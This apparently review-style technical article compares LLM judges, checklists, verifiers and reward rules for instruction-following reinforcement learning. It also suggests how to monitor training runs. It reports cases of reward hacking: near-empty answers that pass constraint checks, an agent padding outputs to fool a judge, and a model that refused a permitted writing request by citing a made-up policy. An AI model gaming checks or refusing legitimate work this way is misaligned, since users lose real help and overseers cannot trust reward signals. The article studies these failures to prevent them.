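With only about 60 test items, no single gain on explicit constraints is conclusive. The drop in Qwen3-8B's average is easier to interpret because it comes largely from safety, where accuracy fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. A checklist written from a harmful request will tend to list what the user wants rather than require a refusal. RLCF's checklists had the same weakness. Their scores picked the better answer in 71.4% of safety pairs on the original RewardBench, compared with 90.5% for ArmoRM.

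The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify Qwen3-8B's errors when it used its own checklists. DeepSeek attributed 34.2% to missing items and 24.1% to items that were too rigid or didn't fit the answers. The researchers trace both problems mainly to writing the checklist before seeing any answers, which RLCF's second method avoids. On explicit constraints, though, many errors occurred because the judge checked the right item incorrectly, which a verifier might fix but a better checklist won't.

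Their alternative is the reusable judging guide that raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 76.1% on explicit constraints. A guide can include conditions and an order of steps, which a plain list of questions can't easily express. But it needs to match the subject. A guide written to check whether responses stay on topic lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 52% to roughly 41%.

Developers can add fixed items to every checklist to cover what users leave unstated. RLCF adds one, with maximum importance, that checks whether the answer addresses the request without excess material and in a suitable tone. The researchers added it after trained models began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. He and colleagues similarly check whether the response is complete and free of odd additions such as self-praise. Neither set covers safety, which needs its own item or judge.

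### Combining the items

Suppose the judge scores each item from 0 to 100, as in RLCF, and the user asks for one question to open a book-club discussion. The scores below are invented.

| Item | One question | Three questions with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Is there exactly one question? | 100 | 0 |
| Does it suit the start of a discussion? | 65 | 95 |
| Does it invite more than a yes or no? | 60 | 95 |
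| Will it interest readers? | 55 | 95 |
| **Average of all four** | **70** | **71** |
| **Veto, then average of the other three** | **60** | **0** |

Averaging the scores ranks the three questions first, even though the judge gave them 0 on the only constraint the user stated. Under a veto, breaking a stated constraint reduces the whole score to zero, so the single question ranks first.

With n equally weighted items, the violating answer wins the average if its mean lead on the other items is more than

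$$\frac{100}{n-1}$$

points. That is 33 points with four items but only 11 with ten. Every extra question about quality therefore makes a violation cheaper, which is a particular problem with generated checklists that contain invented items. Importance weights help but don't remove the problem. If the single-question item counted twice as much as each of the others, the lead would have to be 67 points instead of 33, and an eleven-item checklist would bring it back down to 20.

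A veto gives an answer zero only when it fails a requirement the user stated, while all-or-nothing scoring does so when it fails any item. If the pass mark is 60, the single question fails on interest, both answers score zero, and the judge can't choose between them.

The method needs two additions to work in practice. First, the judge should also be able to veto an answer that doesn't do the task, such as "Thoughts?" Second, if every answer breaks a constraint and so scores zero, the system can rank the answers by the share of stated constraints they satisfy and break ties by quality.

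The main objection to a veto is that judges make mistakes. The judge in SEQUOR wrongly rejected 11.5% of satisfying answers. If an instruction has five constraints and the errors are independent, a fully compliant answer survives with probability

$$0.885^5 \approx 0.54$$

so the veto would discard almost half of the answers that did everything right. In an average, one false alarm among five items costs only a fifth of the score. This is a good reason to give a veto to tested verifiers first, and to let the judge veto on a soft constraint only when several runs agree that the answer breaks it.

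VerIF's own rule is a compromise that averages two scores to get the reward. The code returns 1 if the answer satisfies all the hard constraints, and the judge returns 1 if it satisfies all the soft ones. An answer with three questions and the right tone gets 0.5, as does one with one question and the wrong tone.

He et al. compared three rules by training Llama 4 Maverick with each. Their benchmark has 1,645 expert-written prompts, and an answer is correct only if it satisfies every item on the checklist.

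| Rule used in training | Complex requests | Long conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of items satisfied | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

The paper gives the mixed rule's average as 55.7%, but that repeats the score in the first column. The mean of its three scores is 52.8%, which puts it last of the three rules, not second. The second rule's scores are also strange, since training apparently made the model 11 points worse on complex requests and 13 points better in conversations. Swapped columns would explain this, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

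All-or-nothing scoring performed best, but it had an advantage because the benchmark uses the same rule. He et al. suggest that the share of items satisfied is also a noisier reward because the judge makes errors on single items. The calculation above suggests the opposite, since one such error changes an all-or-nothing score completely. He et al. didn't test a veto limited to stated constraints.

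### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

A judge can apply a checklist to one answer at a time. Comparing two answers side by side makes it more likely that the more attractive one will distract the judge. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested the same judges both ways, on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. They also tested their own procedure, PREPAIR, in which the judge analyzes each answer separately and then uses both analyses to choose between them.

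| Judge | Adversarial: side by side | Separate scores | PREPAIR | Ordinary: side by side | Separate scores | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 51.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 52.3% | 69.5% |

Separate scores were better on the adversarial pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. Part of this difference may come from how the scores were calculated. On LLMBar, the researchers weighted each possible score by its probability, which rarely produces ties, while on MT-Bench they used the score the judge gave. The advantage on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current judges.

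Jeong and colleagues then read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts in side-by-side comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose but gave more weight to other qualities. Where the flaw is a broken constraint, a veto would correct the verdict even if the judge got no better at finding violations.

### Changing the procedure or changing the model

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of 25 open models and 15 judging procedures on four sets of human-labeled pairs, including LLMBar. The procedures' average scores across models ranged from 60.8% to 67.9%, while the models' average scores across procedures varied more, from 50.3% to 84.2%.

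The choice of model seems to matter almost five times as much as the choice of procedure, but the comparison includes models that did no better than guessing. The five best models were less than six points apart, a slightly narrower range than the one for procedures. Both choices therefore matter for a developer who has already ruled out weak judges.

Checklist items need to come from the instruction. A plain prompt with LLMBar's rules averaged 66.2%. Having the judge first write up to three questions about what a good answer needs, much like a short checklist, raised the average to 67.1% and the score on adversarial pairs from 53.5% to 56.2%. Two versions of a comparison on fixed general qualities, such as accuracy and fluency, scored only 42.3% and 40.8% on those pairs. The version that scored 42.3% was also the best procedure on LLMBar's natural pairs and on MT-Bench, so testing it only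 on ordinary answers would not have revealed the weakness.

Weaker models gained more from a good procedure. The best procedure for each test set added an average of 9.4 points for Mistral-7B and 3.2 for Llama-3.1-405B, though both figures are too high because Liu and colleagues chose the best procedure after seeing the results. Procedure can still matter for the much stronger judges of 2026. The guide in *Beyond Rubrics* added 31 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on explicit constraints, and an average over general test sets can hide such a large effect on one kind of error.

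### What the checks cost

Checklists require more judgments than an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer once. RLCF collected 25 scores from the judge for each checklist item, and grading answers to its training instructions took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. With five scores per item, grading took 40 hours, and the trained models did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench.

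In VerIF, the judge, QwQ-32B, received all the soft constraints in one call but still took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs to grade a batch of 512 answers, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate it, using 130,000 of its verdicts. The small judge needed 120 seconds on one GPU, about a twelfth of the computing time. The model trained with this judge scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for the model trained with QwQ-32B and 77.1% for the one trained with the small judge before it learned from QwQ-32B's verdicts.

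PREPAIR needs one extra call per answer. For a single pair judged in both orders, that doubles the calls from two to four. Comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders takes 56 calls, and PREPAIR adds only eight more because the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer.

### Retraining the judge

He and colleagues trained a judge to check checklist items because Llama 4 Maverick did it poorly with prompting alone. Human experts decided whether each answer satisfied each item and wrote down why. The judge first learned to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. It then trained on about 14,000 prompts with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'.

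| Judge | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

The training clearly worked, but it only brought the judge level with o3-mini, a reasoning model that needed no retraining. A stronger model is therefore worth trying first. Retraining makes more sense when the judge has to be cheap to run, or when a team can't send its data to an outside provider.

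*OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write checklists and another to judge answers. The checklist writer learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so its checklists should describe how the two differ. Checklists that don't lead to the preferred answer are discarded. When *Beyond Rubrics* tested the 8-billion-parameter judge on explicit constraints, it scored 43.9% with the checklists and 42.2% without them. Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, scored 30.0%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from training the judge, and the checklists added only 1.7 points. Qwen3-8B without that training did about as well when given a judging guide, scoring 42.8%.

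*OpenRubrics* also includes test pairs in which the same model wrote both answers but only one satisfies every constraint. No one seems to have published a reward model trained only on pairs that differ in a single constraint. The closest result is from Pitis and colleagues, whose reward model became more responsive to instructions after training on pairs where an added sentence could reverse the preference between the answers.

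There is a good argument for trying it. Take "1, 2, 4, 4" and "1, 2, 4", and include the pair twice in the training data, once with an instruction to keep duplicates and once with an instruction to remove them. Suppose the reward model ignores the instruction, so that the gap between its scores for the two answers is always d. Its average loss on the two examples is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log(1 + e^{-d}) + \log(1 + e^{d})\right]$$

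which is lowest when d is zero, at log 2, or about 0.69. A preference for length, layout or lists without repeats can't reduce the loss any further, because whatever helps with one instruction hurts equally with the other. The model can do better only by using the instruction.

Verifiers could label such pairs with little effort for hard constraints, but people would still need to label the soft ones. The test set should include types of constraint that were absent from the training data. Otherwise, a judge could score well by learning what "keep duplicates" means and still ignore an instruction to ask only one question.

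## Training a model on these judgments

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the model also learns from the judge's errors and writes more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore only partly predicts how well it will work as a reward.

### How one wrong verdict changes training

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same prompt:

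$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a user asks for one book-club question and the model writes four answers, only one of which complies. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows A for each answer.

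| Judge's verdicts | One question | Two questions | Three questions | Three questions with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Wrongly accepts the last answer | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Wrongly rejects the first answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes both errors | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

If the judge wrongly accepts the three annotated questions, training reinforces them as strongly as the correct answer. If it instead wrongly rejects the correct answer, the prompt is wasted, but the model doesn't learn to break the constraint. If it makes both errors, training reinforces only the answer that violates the constraint.

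False acceptances also tend to multiply, because the model learns to write more of the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. False rejections tend to become rarer, because the model stops writing the answers that the judge rejects. If a verifier rejects correct answers in bold, for example, the model learns to avoid bold, which does the user little harm. False rejections do more harm when they affect nearly every compliant answer, since the model can then earn a reward only by breaking the constraint.

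### Are hard constraints enough?

If false acceptances are the main danger, a developer might do better to train only on constraints that a program can check. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LLMBar, tested this in *Precision over Diversity* with the 22,000 training items from VerIF. Code checked the hard constraints, Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones, and an answer earned a reward only if it satisfied every constraint.

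The researchers first measured how reliable the graders were. Three experts labeled answers to 100 items with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones. The researchers then compared each grader's verdicts with these labels and reported its precision (normally the share of accepted answers that comply) and the share of violating answers it caught.

| Grader | Precision, hard | Violations caught, hard | Precision, soft | Violations caught, soft |
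|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | 96.0% | 81.2% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole list | 86.0% | 65.7% | 86.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole list | 76.5% | 30.6% | 74.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | 82.6% | 59.3% | 83.5% | 54.7% |

When Qwen3-32B checked the whole list at once, it missed about four in five answers that broke a soft constraint. The sample is small, with especially few violations, and stronger judges now exist. But a judge that missed half as many would still reward many violations.

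The researchers then trained four models on the hard items, the soft items or both. The scores are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Starting model | No training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

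Training on hard constraints alone beat training on soft ones for every model. According to the abstract, it also consistently beat training on the mixture, but it did so for only two of the four models, and the gap between the two was never more than 0.6 points. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favors hard-only training. On CFBench, which includes soft ones, the mixture scored higher for two models and tied for the other two. A fairer conclusion is that training on the hard items alone, 22% of the data, worked about as well as training on the whole set.

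Zeng and colleagues attribute this to false acceptances. The soft-only model earned rewards about 4% higher than the hard-only model during training but scored about 2% lower on tests, and they conclude that it was exploiting the judge. That may be true, but a lenient judge also gives higher rewards to a model that has not learned to exploit it.

They also added false acceptances deliberately, changing the reward to 1 at random with probability p. Values of p up to 10% did no damage, but performance fell as p rose further. Random errors are relatively harmless because a compliant answer always earns 1 and a violating one earns p on average, so a gap of 1 − p still favors compliance. A real judge tends to accept the same kind of violation every time. The gap for that violation is then zero, and the model can learn to exploit the error. The 10% result therefore doesn't show how many errors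 a real judge can make safely.

### The 13.4% gain

In their own training recipe, the researchers drop every item on which the model never earns a reward in a short pilot run. They also allow at most one soft constraint per item, because they found that the judge's accuracy drops when it has to check a second constraint.

The paper reports an average gain of 13.4% over baselines. This figure is in percentage points and compares trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same model without training. The published scores (64.79 and 51.56) give a gain of 13.2 points. The gain over ordinary training on the mixture is 7.5 points.

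Dropping the unrewarded items accounts for most of the gain, since that step alone raised the score to 62.73. It probably helps by removing prompts that provide no training signal for GRPO, because every answer to them gets the same score. It is hard to see how this step improves the judge's precision, since a false acceptance would have counted as a reward and kept the item in. Limiting soft constraints added the last 2.1 points, which more precise judging could explain. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the full recipe also cut the time per training step from 19.6 minutes to 8.2.

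Attention patterns don't settle how training on a narrow set of hard constraints could teach instruction following in general. After training on hard constraints alone, the model gave less attention to the constraint and more to the rest of the request, which Zeng and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had internalized the skill. But *Replay Failures as Successes* shows examples of the opposite, where successful training increased attention to the words of the constraint.

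### The case for varied constraints

In the VerIF experiments, training with code alone improved the IFEval score but lowered the CFBench score, so ignoring soft constraints can hurt performance. The best evidence for including them comes from *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as *Precision over Diversity*. *TinyJudge* replaced the large judge with three small ones of 0.6 billion parameters each, for style, meaning and structure. Each learned from Gemini 3.0 Pro's verdicts on its one kind of constraint.

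Qwen2.5-7B averaged 61.52 after training on hard constraints and these three kinds of soft ones, and 57.85 after training on hard constraints alone. When Qwen3-32B replaced the small judges on the same soft constraints, the average was only 57.25. Soft constraints evidently helped once the judges were good enough. The small judges agreed with Gemini 3.0 Pro more often than Qwen3-32B did (85% against 80%), but they had been trained on Gemini's output, so this doesn't prove they were closer to human judgment. *Precision over Diversity* concedes in an appendix that variety is useful when the rewards are precise.

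*Replay Failures as Successes* also trained on a mixture and improved three models on all seven benchmarks tested. It has no hard-only comparison. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from the models adapting to that judge.

Its method uses the judge's verdicts to delete from an instruction the constraints that the model's answer violated. For example, if the user asks for one question that names a character and the model writes three questions that name a character, the method deletes "one question" from the instruction. The answer is then rewarded as a success under the shortened instruction, but still counts as a failure under the original. This resembles the reversed pairs proposed for retraining judges, because the same answer earns different rewards under different instructions. In all 21 comparisons, models trained this way satisfied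 a larger share of constraints than models given ordinary training. But if the judge misses a violation, the shortened instruction still contains a constraint that the answer breaks, and the answer is still rewarded as a success.

The same experiments compared an all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of constraints satisfied. The share-based reward did better in 17 of 21 comparisons, by at most 2.8 points, even though the final tests used all-or-nothing scoring. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, so neither reward is a safe default.

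### Answers that pass the verifier and ignore the request

Training only on verifiers avoids most cases where an answer that breaks a constraint is accepted, but a verifier also accepts answers that satisfy the constraint and do nothing else. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A model can pass the verifier by returning the word "title" in the brackets.

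They added a judge that ignores the constraints and checks only whether the answer does what the user wanted, and they rewarded an answer only if it passed both checks. On separate prompts designed to elicit such shortcuts, the share on which the model took one fell from 14.5% to 7.6%. With code alone, without any judge, the shortcut rate had reached 65.7% during training. A model trained without the extra check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite its high rate of shortcuts, so the benchmark score did not reveal the problem.

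Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar answers from leading models of 2026. They used IFBench, which adds a hard constraint to a user's request. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how well each answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10. In one case, the constraint required exactly five numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Its answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to have lower quality scores, and adding the constraint lowered their scores the most.

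These comparisons between models don't show that training causes the problem. The OLMo 3 models provide better evidence because their developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the researchers ran their own training as well.

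They trained five configurations of small models, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five hard constraints. The reward was the share of constraints satisfied. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 and quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. In one test, the user asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The starting model complied with a short explanation. The trained model also complied, but its whole answer was "config".

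Even on prompts that the models passed both before and after training, answer quality fell by an average of 1.26 points, compared with 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass. The losses were largest for constraints on words, which were hardest for the models before training, and answers to those prompts also became much shorter.

### A bonus based on likelihood

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a given request and set of constraints, the rule implies that

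$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request, constraints}) \propto P(\text{constraints met} \mid \text{answer, request}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so a good answer needs both terms on the right to be high. The first is the probability that the answer satisfies the constraints, which the verifier checks. The second is the probability of giving that answer to the request without the constraints, which a verifier-only reward leaves out. "Config" scores high on the first term and very low on the second.

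Their method, CALIF, restores the second term in four steps:

1. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The starting model then calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer, given only the request. Call these ℓ₀ for the constrained answer and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one. Normally ℓ₀ is lower.
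3. During training, it calculates the same figure, ℓ, for every new answer.
4. The reward depends on where ℓ falls. Below ℓ₀, the answer gets the ordinary verifier reward. Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it gets a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint. Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO compares answers within a group. If four answers all satisfy the constraints and two earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, which GRPO converts to +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then discourages bare answers such as "config" as strongly as if they had failed the constraints. This may be why quality held up even when the researchers cut the bonus to 0.001. The bonus has less effect when some answers fail the constraints. If two of the four fail, the rewards might be 1.1, 1, 0 and 0, and a bare answer that passes would still get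 +0.90, almost as much as the better one.

The upper limit exists because very probable text can be very poor. In a version without limits, the bonus grew with the answer's probability. The model learned to repeat itself, and its answers more than tripled in length. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
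| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus that grows with probability | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, was a poor substitute. A penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above its starting value.

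Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64, with quality at 4.59. This gain was 43% as large as the one from training on verifiers alone, but many of the extra passes under verifier-only training were nearly empty answers. CALIF did better than the starting models on 40 of 45 measures from three checklist-based benchmarks, including AdvancedIF, compared with 14 for verifier-only training.

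The lower limit has a weakness that the researchers don't discuss. The limit comes from the starting model's own attempt at the constrained request, and the starting models satisfied only about 27% of the IFBench prompts. A reference answer that breaks the constraint may be more natural, and so more probable, than any answer that complies. An answer that avoids the letter "e" and still does the job could then miss the bonus. The method also assumes that the starting model answers ordinary requests well.

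### How much to trust the quality scores

No humans rated the answers. Three LLM judges scored the leading models, but only GPT-5.6 Sol scored the training runs, so its biases affect every quality figure for CALIF.

The judging prompt contained the request without the added constraint, so the judge may have penalized compliance itself. For example, an answer that marks list items with "!?!?", as one user demanded, may look strange to a judge that hasn't seen that demand. This bias can't easily explain the 1.26-point drop on prompts that the models passed both before and after training, since both answers had to meet the same constraint. Length may also have biased the judge. The judging prompt included depth as a criterion, and verifier-only training made answers much shorter, so the judge may have exaggerated the loss in quality. Even without a fine-grained quality score, though, the answer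 "config" clearly fails to explain a function.

The evidence that verifier-only training damages answers is therefore strong, but the size of the damage is uncertain. CALIF's rise in quality from 4.51 to 4.59 is best treated as no change. GPT-5.6 Sol also preferred CALIF's answers to those from verifier-only training, with a 78% win rate counting ties as half, but the same judge gave the quality scores. Human ratings of a few hundred answers would show whether users agree with the judge, and whether they would accept CALIF's lower compliance in exchange for fuller answers.

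The researchers also compared CALIF with a bonus for answers that an LLM judge rated above average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the bonus produced higher quality than CALIF for both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. This comparison favors the bonus, because its training reward used the same prompt as the final evaluation, while CALIF never trained against an LLM judge.

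### Reasoning judges as rewards

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger judge prevents reward hacking, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, then used each judge's scores as the reward for training three other models. The reference judge's prompt emphasized precise instruction following and warned against answers designed to win high scores.

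Models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned nearly perfect rewards from them, while the reference judge's scores for those models fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger judges only delayed it. Giving the largest judge a checklist that the reference judge had written for each instruction didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, but when the researchers read the answers from one of the models, they found it was gaming the judge. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The model refused, claimed that a policy forbade the task, and added text vouching for its refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. This model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a separate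 benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Rewriting the reference judge's prompt to target the strategy didn't stop it.

The answer in this example fails the request completely, but a word counter might not catch it, because the added text also counts towards the 350 words. A verifier would also need a check that the answer does the task, and the model had learned to pass that check without doing the task.

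Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set didn't predict these results. The largest judge without reasoning reached 0.90 with checklists, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 0.86. Of the two, only the reasoning judge led to high scores from the reference judge when used for training, and those scores came from refusals. Judges that learned to reason without copying the reference judge's reasoning failed in the same way as judges without reasoning.

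### What to monitor during training

A team should keep some verifiers out of the reward and run them regularly on types of constraint that the training data doesn't contain. If the reward rises but the scores from these verifiers don't, the model is probably learning to satisfy particular checks or to exploit the judge. Guo and colleagues' prompts that tempt a model to take shortcuts are useful for the same reason. They check the responses for copied placeholders, empty list items, pointless repetition and copied section markers, and keep these checks out of the reward so that the model can't learn to avoid detection.

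The grader needs testing before and during the training run. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes testing a verifier on correct solutions altered in ways known to keep them right or make them wrong. In the same project, an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with complicated code, which led the LLM judge to accept wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped this.

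Answer length is easy to track, and a change in either direction can reveal a problem. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, answers shrank by two-thirds under verifier-only rewards and more than tripled when the model was rewarded for probable text. It is best to plot length separately for each type of constraint, because an average can hide a sharp drop in length on prompts with word limits. Stable length doesn't rule out problems, since a model can replace a useful answer with an equally long refusal.

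People therefore need to read some of the answers, preferably those with the highest rewards and those on prompts that the model used to fail and now passes. If 5% of answers use a trick, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The readers should see the original request and check first whether the answer does the job, then whether it follows each constraint. They also need to keep checking throughout the run. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the sudden rise in scores that accompanied the refusals began only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so finding no problems in a sample from the first few hundred steps would have been falsely reassuring.
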